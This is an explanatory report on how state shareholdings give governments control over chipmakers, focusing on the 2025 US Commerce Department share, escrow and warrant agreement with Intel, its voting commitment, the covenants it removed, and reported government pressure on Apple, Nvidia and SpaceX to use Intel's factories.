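# State shareholding in chipmakers and the control it gives governments

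## What a shareholding lets a government decide

State shareholding in chipmakers means that a government owns part of a company that designs or manufactures semiconductors. Some of these stakes are decades old, but the subject drew new attention in August 2025, when the US government became the largest single holder of Intel's common stock, according to *Intel and the New State Capitalism* (Tierney, 2025). Japan followed in 2026 with an investment in Rapidus, a young company that aims to mass-produce advanced chips. AI systems train and run on such chips, so a state that could direct a chipmaker might also influence who gets computing power and on what terms. Whether shares give a state that power depends on the rights attached to them and on company law.

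### Profits and control

A share usually gives its owner a claim on money and some control rights. The money can come from dividends, a rise in the share price, and part of whatever remains if the company closes. Control rights are rights to make, block or approve a company decision. An ordinary share carries some of each, but a company can separate them. Section 151 of Delaware's corporation law (*Subchapter V. Stock and Dividends*) lets a company issue stock with full, limited or no voting rights.

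After the 2008 financial crisis, the US government bought non-voting preferred securities, which rank ahead of ordinary shares for dividends, in 707 banks (Davidoff, 2011). Because shares can carry different rights, the size of a stake is a poor guide to its power. A state could own 30 percent of a company in non-voting stock and have no say in electing the board, while another state could stop a merger with a single special share.

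An owner can also give up control by contract. The owner of a passive stake has agreed not to use it to direct the company, and an owner that makes a voting commitment promises to vote in a set way, often with the board. Semafor's *Intel sovereign wealth stake is bad news for shareholders* reported that the US government made such a commitment at Intel, with limited exceptions.

### Why shareholders do not run the company

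Delaware law sets the internal rules for most large American companies, including Intel. About 65 percent of S&P 500 companies had Delaware charters in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026). Under Section 141(a), in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, the board manages or directs the management of the company's business and affairs, unless the law or the company's charter provides otherwise. The board hires the executives, who run the business from day to day.

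Directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the company and its stockholders. If most of them have no conflicting interest in a decision, and they make it carefully and in good faith, a court will not second-guess it, even if it turns out badly. *The Delaware Way*, a State of Delaware publication, calls this protection the business judgment rule and describes it as the centrepiece of the state's corporation law. A large shareholder who dislikes a lawful decision can complain, sell its shares or try to change the board, but it cannot give the chief executive orders.

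Suppose a government owns a tenth of a chipmaker and wants the company to turn away a customer. Managers usually make that kind of decision, though a very large contract might go to the board. Delaware's code does not require a shareholder vote on whether to accept a customer. Shareholders do vote on selling all or substantially all of the company's assets, and on closing the company down, under sections 271 and 275 in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter X. Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up*. Even after shareholders approve such a sale, the board may abandon it.

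The government could try to force a vote by submitting a shareholder proposal, a resolution that a company must print in its voting materials if it meets federal rules. Those rules let a company leave out proposals about its "ordinary business". When the SEC (1998), the US securities regulator, explained this exclusion, it listed hiring, production quantity and the choice of suppliers as examples of matters that shareholders cannot practically oversee. It did not list the choice of customers, but that seems no less ordinary than the choice of suppliers. In a related case, reproduced by FindLaw, a federal appeals court let Wal-Mart exclude a proposal that dealt directly with what it sold on its shelves.

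The SEC's *Shareholder Proposals Staff Legal Bulletin No. 14M (CF)* (2025) restates an exception for proposals on significant social policy issues. A resolution about selling chips to a foreign army might qualify. But winning the vote would not bind the company, because nearly all shareholder proposals are recommendations. The Congressional Research Service traces this to state law, under which shareholders generally may not order a company to take a particular action. Shareholders may lose even the ability to put recommendations to a vote. In October 2025 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, signalled that staff would let companies exclude such proposals if a lawyer's opinion found them improper under Delaware law.

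### The routes to control

**Ordinary votes.** Shareholders' main power is to elect the directors who make the company's decisions. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter VII. Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, they do this at an annual meeting, normally with one vote per share. The candidates with the most votes win, unless the company has adopted a stricter rule. Most other proposals need a majority of the shares present at the meeting or represented by proxy. If 80 of a company's 100 shares take part, a resolution needs 41 votes, so a government with 10 shares needs 31 more from the other 70. A sale of the whole business needs a majority of all voting shares, which is 51 votes in this example, so the government would need 41 more.

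A majority owner, by contrast, can usually remove directors without giving a reason. The exception is a company that elects only part of its board each year. If its directors serve staggered terms in three groups, shareholders can remove a director early only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise, and a new majority owner may have to wait through two annual elections before its nominees fill most of the seats. Delaware law also recognises control below 50 percent, but a tenth of the votes falls well short of the tests in the Delaware Code. A "controlling stockholder" must have a majority of the votes, a right to put its own choices in a majority of board seats, or at least a third of the votes together with managerial power equivalent to a majority owner's.

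**Board seats.** A company's charter can let the holders of one class of stock elect their own directors, and can even give those directors extra votes. A board seat brings a state much closer to decisions about customers than a shareholder meeting would, because a director hears about problems early, can question executives, and votes on whatever reaches the board. Without extra votes, though, one director on a board of ten can easily be outvoted. Directors also owe a legal duty of loyalty to the company and all its shareholders, even if a single shareholder put them on the board.

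Kahan and Rock (2010), in *When the Government is the Controlling Shareholder*, examined what that duty means for directors whom a government nominates. They imagined a finance company controlled by the US Treasury, which wants it to lend on generous terms to a carmaker the Treasury also controls. Two of the seven directors are Treasury nominees. They tell the board how much the loans matter to the government, the others consider the value of staying friendly with an owner that is also a regulator, and all seven vote for the loans. The nominees did nothing wrong by reporting the Treasury's views truthfully. But if the directors knew the loans were bad for the company and approved them only because of the pressure, they arguably acted without good faith and could be personally liable. They might answer that keeping the government happy was itself good for the company, but Kahan and Rock thought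 it unsettled whether a Delaware court would accept this. A chipmaker's board that dropped a profitable customer at a government's request would face much the same question.

**Class shares and vetoes.** A class share carries different rights from an ordinary share. Its votes can depend on outside events, including a decision by a named person or body, and it can convert into another class when a stated event occurs. A golden share, often a single share, lets its holder veto listed decisions whatever the size of its stake. A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a fixed price, sometimes only after a stated event, and can turn a small holding into a larger one.

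The control a veto gives a government depends on which decisions it covers. A veto over moving the headquarters abroad gives no say over who the company sells to. A veto over supply contracts above a certain size would let the government block a large sale to one buyer, but not force the company to sell the same chips to another.

**Information rights.** A government would need to know about a chipmaker's sales to steer them, but an ordinary shareholder has only a narrow right to inspect company records. Under the Delaware Code, the purpose of an inspection must be reasonably related to the owner's interest as a shareholder. The shareholder can then see a defined set of records, including board minutes, papers that went to the board and annual financial statements, but not order books or customer files. The board papers may contain some customer information, but the company can black out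 whatever has no specific connection to the stated purpose. To get other records, a shareholder must show a court a compelling need, with clear and convincing evidence that the particular records are essential. A state that wanted to trace where chips ended up might not meet the purpose requirement, because it would be asking more as a regulator than as an investor. Directors have a broader right to see company records for purposes connected with their job, so the access that comes with a board seat can be more useful than the vote.

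A covenant is a promise in a funding contract to do or not do something, with penalties for breach. A government can obtain one by lending or granting money, without owning shares, or it can negotiate similar promises as part of a share purchase. Section 122(18), in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter II. Powers*, allows a company to promise a current or future shareholder that it will take certain actions, avoid others, or ask for consent first, as long as the promise doesn't conflict with the company's charter.

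A recent Delaware case tested the limits of such promises. The investment bank Moelis & Company had given its founder approval rights over more than 18 kinds of action, including material contracts (Baker Donelson, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision*). Delaware's Court of Chancery held that the approval requirement took too much authority from the board, though it thought a similar term might well be valid in a commercial contract (opinion on the Delaware Courts site). The state's Supreme Court later reversed the decision because the lawsuit had come too late, and left the question of board authority open (Governance Intelligence). For agreements made after 1 August 2024, section 122(18) clearly permits a wide range of these terms.

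A chipmaker could promise a government shareholder that it will not supply certain customers without the government's consent. This is probably the most direct way to give a government shareholder a say over which customers the company supplies, but that power would come from the promise, since a 10 percent shareholding alone would give no such right.

Governments can also influence a company by asking, without using any shareholder right. Kahan and Rock argued that ownership gives officials almost unlimited informal chances to press a company, and makes the pressure harder for outsiders to see. In one of their examples, Barney Frank, a Massachusetts congressman, telephoned the chief executive of General Motors in 2009, when the Treasury held 60 percent of the company. GM then kept open a distribution centre in Massachusetts that it had planned to close, although Frank had no vote at its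 shareholder meetings.

It is hard to tell how much of this influence comes from the shares. Kahan and Rock wrote about stakes of roughly 30 to 80 percent in companies that had recently needed rescue. A government that owns a tenth of a chipmaker may also regulate it, buy from it and subsidize it, and any of these roles could make executives responsive to its requests. Delaware law also lets a company do any lawful business that its directors find to be in aid of governmental authority, which gives a willing board some room to cooperate.

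Other shareholders have weak protection against such pressure. Courts can review a private controlling owner's dealings with its company for fairness, but sovereign immunity, the rule that a state can be sued only where it has consented, blocks most such claims against the federal government. Kahan and Rock found possible claims under three federal statutes but considered the chances uncertain under all of them. In a companion article with the same title, *When the Government is the Controlling Shareholder*, Kahan and Rock (2011) examined ways to insulate companies from political owners, including non-voting stock, independent directors and trusts, and concluded that none held much promise. A passive stake can therefore still carry influence, because a government that gives up its legal power to vote can still press managers informally.

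### Who makes AI chips, and who sells them

Several companies usually share the work of producing an AI chip. A designer such as Nvidia or AMD designs the circuits and owns the design, but has no chip factory. A foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. The largest foundry is TSMC of Taiwan. After further steps that join the processor to fast memory, the designer sells the product to cloud companies and AI developers, often through server manufacturers. Intel designs and makes its own processors and also runs a foundry for other companies. A foundry's customers are therefore mostly chip designers, and an AI developer that wants more processors normally deals with the designer or a cloud company.

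Few firms can make leading-edge chips. A factory costs well over ten billion dollars and needs lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells commercially. Engineers also spend years learning to make a new process yield enough working chips to be profitable, and they learn fastest with large orders, which go mainly to foundries with a good record. TSMC, Samsung and Intel are the main companies at or near the frontier. Contrary Research's *Intel and the Rise of US Tech Nationalization* describes the United States as effectively reliant on Taiwan for nearly all advanced chip production. Chip design is also hard to enter, because AI developers have built much of their software around particular chips, above all Nvidia's.

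### Three uses a government might have for its shares

Because there are so few suppliers, a government might hope to use a shareholding to influence customer allocation, meaning which buyers get a chipmaker's limited output and in what order. It might want domestic companies served before foreign ones, or military orders before commercial ones. A foundry divides its factory capacity among chip designers, so favouring an American designer does not determine which AI companies will receive the finished chips.

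A government might also use its shareholding to have security features built into the hardware, such as a function that reports a chip's approximate location or one that stops the chip working without a valid licence. The chip's designer does most of that work. A state with shares only in a foundry would part-own a company that manufactures these features but does not normally decide whether a chip has them.

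Owning shares might also help a government enforce compute controls, the rules that limit who may obtain advanced AI chips or the computing power they provide. Export law already binds a chipmaker whether or not the state owns any of it, so shares would help only if they gave the government better information about buyers or a way to make the company check buyers more strictly than the law requires.

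## The 2025 agreement between Intel and the US government

In November 2024 the US Commerce Department agreed to give Intel up to $7.865 billion, mostly for factories in Arizona, Oregon, New Mexico and Ohio. The money came from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chipmaking in the United States. It was a grant, so the government received no shares. Under Intel's *Direct Funding Agreement* (2024), the company would collect the money in stages as it met milestones for each project.

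By August 2025 Intel had collected about $2.2 billion of its grant. On 22 August it signed a second contract, the Warrant and Common Stock Agreement, under which the government would pay the rest early and receive Intel shares. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Intel chief executive Lip-Bu Tan signed it, as did President Donald Trump. The text is in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors.

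### What the government paid and received

The agreement covers $8.87 billion in payments that the government had already promised Intel. Of this, $5.695 billion was the unpaid part of the factory grant, and $3.175 billion was for Secure Enclave, a programme that pays Intel to make chips for defence and intelligence use. In return, the Commerce Department received two blocks of shares and warrants.

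| What Intel issued | Number | Price per share | When Commerce can vote the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares for the factory grant | 274,583,000 | $20.74 | As soon as it receives them |
| Escrowed shares for Secure Enclave | 158,740,000 | $20.00 | After Intel releases them |
| Warrants | 240,516,150 | $20.00 | Only if Intel's holding in its foundry business falls below 51 percent and Intel then chooses to deliver shares |

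The government's shares are ordinary common stock with voting rights, although some press coverage called them non-voting. The government has promised to cast most of its votes as Intel's board recommends.

The price of $20.74 seems to follow from the size of the stake. Intel had 4,377 million shares outstanding at the end of June 2025, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report. The two blocks total 433,323,000 shares, or 9.9 percent of that number. Dividing the Secure Enclave money by $20 gives the 158,740,000 escrowed shares. That left 274,583,000 shares for the $5.695 billion grant, or $20.74 each.

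The familiar figure of 9.9 percent is the government's shares as a percentage of Intel's share count before the deal. The same shares are 9.0 percent of the enlarged share count. The warrants cover exactly another 5 percent of that enlarged count.

Both prices were below the market price at the time, and Intel told investors that the deal would dilute existing shareholders. The company had expected to receive the same money as grants, which would have cost those shareholders nothing, but now had to issue stock for it.

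### The escrowed shares and the size of the holding

Intel keeps the escrowed shares in its own name until it receives Secure Enclave money. Until then, Commerce cannot vote or sell the shares and has no economic rights in them. Each $20 Intel receives releases one share, so a $200 million payment would release 10 million shares.

When the period for Secure Enclave payments ends, Commerce gets half of any shares still in escrow without further payment, and Intel cancels the rest. This applies whatever the reason for the missing payments, even if the government withheld them. If the government paid half of the $3.175 billion and then stopped, it would have 79.4 million shares for that money and would get another 39.7 million without paying for them.

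On the shares alone, this rule could make it more profitable for the government to withhold payment when Intel's share price is below $40. If Commerce pays $20 for an escrowed share with a market price of P, it gains P − 20. If it never pays, it ends up with half a share for each one in escrow, worth P/2. P − 20 is greater than P/2 only when P is above $40. However, withholding the money would also put at risk the defence chipmaking it supports.

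Intel has released the escrowed shares slowly. It reported that 143 million were still in escrow on 27 June 2026, so Commerce had received about 16 million in ten months. Commerce should also have all 274.6 million shares for the factory grant, because Intel received $5.7 billion from the government in the third quarter of 2025, according to TelecomTV's *Intel reports third-quarter 2025 financial results* (2025).

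Together these come to about 290 million shares, or 5.8 percent of the 5,043 million outstanding in June 2026. The government could not yet sell any shares then. Its voting stake had started at about 5.9 percent and never reached 9.9 percent. Even if Intel released every remaining escrowed share, the government would hold only about 8.4 percent, because Intel's share count has grown since the deal. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, put $2 billion into Intel stock in 2025, and Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion.

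Although the government's percentage is smaller than the headline figure, its holding has become very valuable. Intel must release the escrowed shares to the government at $20 each, whatever the market price, and it records the cost of this obligation as a liability. In June 2026 the liability was $15.6 billion, or about $109 for each share in escrow, which implies a market price well over $100. At that price, the government's 290 million shares were worth more than $30 billion, and the government had a strong financial reason to keep paying for the shares still in escrow.

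Because of the same promise, Intel recorded a $13.6 billion loss in the first half of 2026, which made up most of its $14.8 billion net loss for the period. The $13.6 billion reflects the rise in the value of the promised shares over those six months, and Intel paid out no cash.

### The foundry warrants

The warrants give Intel a reason to keep control of its factories. Intel's foundry business had an operating loss of $4.5 billion in the first half of 2026, and only about 4 percent of its revenue came from outside customers. A board under pressure to cut losses might well consider selling the business.

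Commerce can exercise the warrants only if a transaction leaves Intel with less than 51 percent of the foundry business. Intel could sell a 49 percent stake, or move the business into a subsidiary that it owns, without making the warrants exercisable. They expire in August 2030, five years after they were issued.

Even if Intel sold its foundry business, Commerce might not gain any shares or votes, because the contract lets Intel choose between paying cash and delivering stock. The cash amount is the gap between the market price and $20, multiplied by the number of warrants. At a market price of $100, the gap is $80 and Intel would owe about $19.2 billion for all the warrants. It could instead deliver stock of the same value, which would be about 192 million shares.

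The warrants do not amount to a veto either, because Intel's board can still sell the business if it is willing to bear the cost. That cost would be about $2.4 billion at a share price of $30, and nothing at $20 or less. The warrants would therefore discourage a sale least when Intel's shares were doing badly, which is also when investors might press hardest for one.

### Limits on selling the shares

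Commerce could not sell its shares or warrants in the first year, which ended in late August 2026. It may now sell them only through broadly syndicated offerings, in which a group of banks sells to many investors, or through similar sales such as government auctions. It cannot privately sell the whole block to a rival chipmaker or a foreign wealth fund, but it may use the shares as security for a loan.

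Intel has to help with these sales, within limits. It need not assist with an underwritten offering of fewer than about 101 million shares and warrants, which is 15 percent of the total, or with more than two such offerings in twelve months. If the board thinks an offering would seriously harm the company, Intel can delay it for up to 45 days at a time and 90 days in a year.

The voting commitment binds only Commerce, so anyone who bought its shares could vote them against the board on any matter.

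### The duty to vote with the board

Section 4.6 of the agreement contains the voting commitment. It covers the shares that Commerce received in the deal and any that it later gets through the warrants. For those shares, Commerce must:

- attend shareholder meetings, in person or by proxy, so that its shares count towards the minimum attendance for a valid vote;
- vote for every director and every proposal that Intel's board recommends;
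- vote against every other candidate and proposal;
- refuse to support outsiders who seek shareholder approval by written consent, a way of acting without a meeting, unless the board recommends it.

Suppose an investor proposed that Intel's foundry serve American chip designers before foreign ones. If the board did not recommend the proposal, Commerce would have to vote against it, even if the administration supported it. Section 4.6 does not stop Commerce from submitting such a proposal itself, but without the board's backing, Commerce would normally have to vote against its own resolution.

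Intel's summary describes the commitment as covering any common stock that Commerce holds, but section 4.6 covers only shares from the deal. The agreement does not limit further purchases, so Commerce could buy more Intel stock on the market and vote those shares freely. Intel also warned investors that only Commerce had bound itself and that no other agency had agreed to support the deal.

The government's votes make Intel's directors more secure. Suppose that shareholders with 70 percent of Intel's stock vote, including the government, which owns 9.9 percent and must vote with the board. Opponents of the board need more than half of the votes cast, or just over 35 percent of all shares. These must come from the other 60.1 percent, so the opponents need more than 58 percent of the other shareholders' votes. If no large block had to follow the board, they would need only a bare majority.

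Opponents need a fraction T/2 ÷ (T − g) of the votes cast by other shareholders, where T is turnout and g is the government's stake, both as percentages of all shares. With the June 2026 stake of 5.8 percent, that is about 55 percent at 70 percent turnout and about 57 percent at 50 percent turnout. Intel acknowledged that the arrangement would reduce the voting influence of other shareholders.

The Commerce Department has given up the option of backing the board's opponents in most votes, so its ordinary voting power does little to help it direct the company.

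### When the government can vote freely

Section 4.6 also lists three kinds of vote in which Commerce may do as it wishes.

The first covers votes on actions by Intel that would breach the share agreement or the warrants. For example, if shareholders proposed that Intel refuse to release the escrowed shares, Commerce could vote against the proposal whatever the board recommended.

Commerce can also vote freely on attempts to end or materially harm Intel's relationship with the federal government. This is the broadest exception, because the contract does not define the relationship and includes every federal department in it. The exception would probably cover a vote on leaving defence work. It might also cover a merger with a foreign company, if the government could show that the new owner would damage the relationship. Such a merger would need shareholder approval, and Commerce's votes could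 change a close result.

The last of the three covers votes that would seriously impair Intel's ability to meet its obligations under the agreement or the warrants. For instance, Intel has to keep enough unissued shares to satisfy the warrants, so Commerce could oppose a charter change that left too few.

These exceptions matter most when the board supports something the government dislikes. If outsiders wanted to harm the relationship and the board opposed them, Commerce would have to vote with the board anyway.

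Under a separate clause, Commerce never has to vote in a way inconsistent with applicable "Laws". The contract defines that word very broadly to include guidelines, official interpretations and applicable "requests" from any government authority, "whether or not having the force of law". Read literally, a request from the Defense Department might release Commerce from its duty to support the board. Commerce might even rely on a request of its own, although a court could well refuse to let one side escape a promise so easily. The drafters may not have had voting in mind when they wrote this definition, because it also applies to Intel's assurances about its own legal compliance.

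The agreement does not name anyone to decide whether an exception applies. Commerce could cast its votes, and Intel would then have to sue in either the US District Court for the District of Columbia or the Court of Federal Claims. Intel described enforcement against the government as "inherently uncertain" because of the defences available to the government.

Even if the exceptions were read very generously, the government would have no say in Intel's choice of customers, because shareholders rarely vote on it. Commerce would also be unable to block anything by itself with less than a tenth of the shares.

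### How Commerce can change the agreement

Both sides must normally sign any amendment, but Section 5.2 lets Commerce, though not Intel, change any provision by itself to the extent that a later change in federal statutes requires. For example, if Congress passed a law requiring federal agencies to vote their shares independently of company boards, Commerce could remove the voting commitment without Intel's consent.

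Commerce can change the contract only as far as a new law requires, and a change in its own policy is not enough. For example, a statute that dealt only with voting would not entitle Commerce to lower the price of the warrants.

It is less clear whether Commerce needs an act of Congress. Under section 1.3, references to a statute include the rules and regulations made under it. Commerce might therefore argue that a new regulation is enough, perhaps even one it wrote itself. Intel could reply that section 5.2 mentions only statutes and that the wider reading would let the department create its own reasons to amend the contract.

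Intel faces other legal risks. It told investors that Congress, the courts or a later administration could find all or part of the deal unauthorized, and a shareholder has since challenged the deal in court.

### What the government gave up

Most of the government's contractual control over Intel came from the original grant agreement. To collect a payment, Intel had to complete a milestone, submit invoices and wait for the Commerce Department to confirm that it had met the conditions. As long as billions of dollars remained unpaid, the company had a strong reason to build what it had promised.

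Intel's *Implementing Amendment to Direct Funding Agreement* (2025), dated 27 August, removed the milestone schedule and the conditions for each payment. The Commerce Department agreed to release the remaining $5.695 billion as soon as practicable. Intel only had to certify that it had already spent at least the full value of the award on eligible costs.

The amendment also ended the government's right to a share of the profits. Under the original agreement, Intel would pay Commerce a percentage of each project's total cash flow above an agreed threshold. The published version leaves out the percentages, but it names the Arizona, Ohio and New Mexico projects and caps each one's payments at 75 percent of the grant money it received. The full grants for those projects came to $5.94 billion, so the government could have recovered at most about $4.5 billion, far less than it has already gained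 on its shares.

The agreement also removed the annexes on reporting, construction wages and workforce programmes, and most of the covenants. The reporting duties had included annual accounts, and the profit-sharing terms had required figures on individual projects. Shareholders receive accounts for the whole company, which show much less about any particular factory.

Commerce also has less say over where Intel spends the money. The original agreement assigned a fixed sum to each group of factories. Intel can now move money between projects, as long as no single project receives more than $3 billion. For example, it could move all $1.5 billion for Ohio to Fab 42, an existing factory in Arizona.

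### The covenants that survived

Five grounds for declaring Intel in default remain. Intel must spend the grant only on eligible costs and keep its commitments to workers and communities under the CHIPS Act. Commerce can still reclaim money if a project is not complete by a set date. The guardrail provisions, which restrict a recipient's expansion and technology sharing in countries of concern, still apply. The original agreement's bar on prohibited persons and foreign entities of concern, which include companies controlled by the Chinese or Russian government, also remains in force.

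Some of these protections may have had little practical effect once Intel received the money. The bar on foreign entities and the commitments to workers apply only during the "period of performance", which ends when the projects are complete. The amendment redefined completion so that all the projects count as complete once Intel's total spending on their eligible costs reaches the amount of the maximum award.

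Intel had to certify that it had already spent that much before it could receive the $5.695 billion. On this reading, the period of performance and the two promises had both ended by the time the payment arrived. The right to reclaim money for unfinished projects is probably weak for the same reason, since a half-built factory can now count as complete.

The amendment puts no such time limit on the guardrail provisions, the most important covenant to survive. They cover Intel's activities in certain foreign countries but do not govern which customers it serves in the US.

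### Whether control fell as ownership rose

The US government's formal control over Intel's factory projects clearly fell after the August 2025 agreement. Before it, the government owned no Intel shares but could withhold money, demand reports and enforce a long list of covenants. Afterwards it held almost 6 percent of the shares, had to vote most of them with the board, and had far fewer covenants to enforce.

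The share agreement replaced only part of what the Commerce Department had lost. The original contract gave the department remedies if control of Intel changed. Under the new agreement, a company that takes over Intel must accept Intel's obligations to the department, and a sale of the foundry business can allow the government to exercise its warrants. Neither term lets the government forbid a takeover.

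Commerce did not gain a seat on the board or a right to regular reports. When Commerce is selling shares, it can inspect Intel's records and question its staff, but only as far as a seller normally would before a public offering. That access could briefly give Commerce more information than an ordinary shareholder receives, but would be a poor way to monitor where chips go.

Critics have said that the deal lacked conditions, and the text of the agreement largely supports that criticism. Intel did not promise to build another factory, protect jobs, win outside customers or reserve capacity for American buyers. Most of its promises concern the shares. It must keep them listed on a stock exchange, pay the Commerce Department's legal costs and help the department sell them.

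The administration answers that taxpayers received something valuable for money the government had already agreed to give away. In the contract's opening lines, the two sides call the shares and warrants "appropriate compensation" for the payments. The financial results so far support this argument, because the shares cost the government about $6 billion up to June 2026 and were worth at least five times as much. Dropping the milestones can also be defended, since Intel had to show that it had already spent the full value of the award on eligible costs.

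The complaint about control still holds even if the return is good. The government could have taken the shares and kept the covenants, because owning stock did not require it to delete them. Intel might have refused those terms or asked for a higher share price, but the government would have kept more power over how the company used the grant.

The government's main remaining contractual hold on Intel is the Secure Enclave programme, which the parties left out of the release. In June 2026 the government still had about $2.9 billion to pay under the programme, judging by the number of shares in escrow, and Intel must meet the programme's conditions to receive it.

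## How the US government has used its position at Intel

During negotiations over the Intel deal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government would take non-voting shares so that it could not influence Intel's management, according to Value the Markets' *Trump administration vying to own a big stake in Intel*. The final agreement instead gave Commerce voting shares and a voting commitment. When Intel announced the deal in August 2025, it described the government's ownership as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights.

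US officials have lobbied large American technology companies to use Intel's factories, and Intel's executives regularly brief officials on the business. The main account of this activity is the Wall Street Journal's *The White House Made Fixing Intel Its Pet Project. It’s Working* (10 July 2026).

### Briefings without information rights

Lip-Bu Tan, Intel's chief executive, goes to Washington about once a month to meet Commerce officials and speaks regularly with Lutnick about Intel's customers and the progress of its business. Every quarter, Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, briefs Bill Frauenhofer, a former semiconductor banker who leads the department's work on chips. Frauenhofer's staff meet Intel executives in Washington and at the company's California headquarters to follow its new manufacturing technology. The Chinese-language article *强力施压苹果、英伟达，为了扶持英特尔，白宫“手段尽出”*, by 龙, has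 the fullest summary of these parts of the Journal's report. eWeek's *White House Encouraged Apple to Use Intel Foundry* (2026) also describes regular contact between Commerce and Intel's executives.

The briefings are consistent with Intel's statement that the stake carries no information rights. Such rights would let Commerce demand a briefing and sue if Intel refused. As things stand, Tan can legally stop the visits at any time, but he would probably find that difficult because Commerce is Intel's largest shareholder and influences the terms on which the company trades abroad.

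Commerce may now learn more about Intel's customers than a Delaware court would let an ordinary shareholder see. The briefings also replace some of the reporting that the department stopped requiring when it amended Intel's grant, although Intel now chooses what to tell officials. None of the summaries of the Journal's report mentions order books, prices or shipping records. To enforce limits on AI computing power, a government would need to know where the finished chips go, which an official does not learn from hearing that Apple is close to signing a contract.

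The briefings probably do not depend on the shares. Tan had already spoken with Lutnick in April 2025, four months before the deal, according to CTech's *Intel CEO sought help from Nadella and Huang before meeting Trump*, which carries Reuters reporting. Any company waiting for billions of dollars in grants would want to stay in touch with the department that pays out the money. Intel has also strengthened its lobbying. Tan had the government affairs team report directly to him, and in December 2025 the company announced that one of Trump's economic advisers would lead the team.

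Commerce officials also use their contact with Intel to press for things they want, such as more advanced packaging at its New Mexico site. Advanced packaging joins several pieces of silicon, often including fast memory, into a single component, and most leading AI processors need it. Because the amended grant lets Intel move money between projects, officials have to persuade the company to spend more there.

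Intel seems to have needed little persuading, and there is no sign that officials made it build something it would otherwise have rejected. Zinsner told investors in January 2026 that packaging could soon bring the foundry billions of dollars in revenue, and both the company and the government see packaging as Intel's best chance to compete with TSMC. By April the backlog of packaging orders was growing, according to Intel's *1Q2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

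### The request to Apple during the tariff talks

In August 2025 the Trump administration was proposing a 100 percent tariff on imported semiconductors, which would have raised costs across Apple's products. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, went to Washington to argue against it. During the talks, Trump and Lutnick urged him to have Intel make some of Apple's chips, according to MacRumors' *Apple Agreed to Intel Chips Amid White House Tariff Talks* (2026), another summary of the Journal's report. Apple won an exemption after pledging to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in the United States, although it had already planned many of those investments.

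Cook had good reason to take the suggestion seriously because he was asking the president for relief from a very costly tariff, though MacRumors does not report that Trump made the exemption conditional on an order for Intel. Apple had no contract with Intel at that point, and news of a preliminary one came nine months later.

The request may have come before the government owned any Intel shares. Cook's visit was in the same month as the share agreement, and 龙 writes that the government took its stake afterwards. In either case, the pressure on Apple came from the tariff, and Trump could have made the same request for a company in which the government owned no shares.

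### Nvidia

Within weeks of the share agreement, Nvidia announced that it would invest $5 billion in Intel and buy custom data-centre processors from it. Tom's Hardware reported that the companies also planned PC chips combining Intel's processor designs with Nvidia's graphics.

Lutnick repeatedly met Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as well as Cook and Elon Musk, to try to interest them in working with Intel (Kachwala, *Apple, Intel have reached preliminary chip-making deal, WSJ reports*, Reuters, May 2026). MacRumors reported that the administration put similar pressure on Nvidia as on Apple. Nvidia also had a reason of its own to want the Commerce Department's goodwill, because the department decides whether Nvidia may export its most advanced chips to China.

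However, Huang was helping Intel before the government had a stake. Trump publicly demanded Tan's resignation on 7 August 2025 over Tan's past investments in China. Before Tan went to the White House to defend himself, he asked Huang and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to vouch for him, CTech reported. Huang called Tan a "long-time friend" when they announced their companies' partnership.

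The deal also made commercial sense for Nvidia. Its AI processors work alongside general-purpose ones, and much of the software in data centres and PCs runs on the kind Intel makes. The deal gave Nvidia custom versions of Intel's processors and a stronger position in PCs.

Government pressure may have helped bring in Nvidia's money, but it did not persuade Nvidia to have Intel manufacture its AI chips, which would have been the most valuable kind of order for Intel's foundry. Two people told Reuters that Nvidia tested 18A, the process Intel uses for its newest processors, but stopped moving forward.

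### SpaceX

In April 2026 SpaceX announced that Intel would join Terafab, Elon Musk's plan for a large AI chip complex in Austin, Texas, and help design, make and package chips for it. Musk said that Tesla would use Intel's next manufacturing process, 14A, at the site.

The evidence of government influence is weaker here than for Apple. Lutnick met Musk repeatedly, and MacRumors included SpaceX among the companies the administration had pressed. But neither MacRumors nor Kachwala describes a specific threat or promise, such as a tariff exemption or a federal contract.

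Musk needed a partner like Intel in any case. Neither SpaceX nor Tesla had run a leading-edge chip factory, and TSMC had very little spare capacity. Intel had experienced engineers and needed customers for a process it was developing. The deal also covered future production at a complex Musk had not yet built, so it committed him to less than an order for chips from Intel's existing factories would have.

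### Apple's agreement

The Journal reported in May 2026 that Apple and Intel had reached a preliminary manufacturing deal after more than a year of talks. If that is right, the talks began before the government took its stake, and probably before Cook's tariff meetings. *President Trump claims Apple has agreed to buy chips from Intel* (Wheatley, 2026) gives the length of the talks as close to a year, which would also make it likely that they started first.

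Trump announced the deal himself on 18 June. Axios' *Intel shares surge 11% after Trump touts deal with Apple* (2026) quotes him as writing that Apple would work with Intel to "design and build its Chips in America". Apple designs its own chips, so Intel would only manufacture them. The announcement surprised Intel's executives, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Goswami's *Intel, Apple were in talks for months about chip deal* (2026). Neither company confirmed the deal that day, according to James's *Trump says Apple has agreed to 'build' chips with Intel* (2026).

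The case for government influence is strongest for this deal, because the Journal described a direct request from the president during negotiations over something Apple badly wanted. It also reported that the government had played a major role in getting Apple to negotiate. Quartz's (2026) account of the Journal's reporting goes further and credits the government's stake with making Apple willing to engage. The stake cannot have started the talks if they predated it, but it may have made Apple take them more seriously, since Intel was less likely to abandon its factories with the government behind it.

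Apple also had a practical reason to look for another manufacturer. AI companies were taking up much of TSMC's new capacity, and Cook had said that supply constraints were holding back iPhone sales. Bloomberg reported that Apple had held exploratory talks with both Intel and Samsung, which suggests it wanted a second supplier and would consider one in which Washington owned no shares. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, thought the shortage was making customers look harder at Intel than they normally would.

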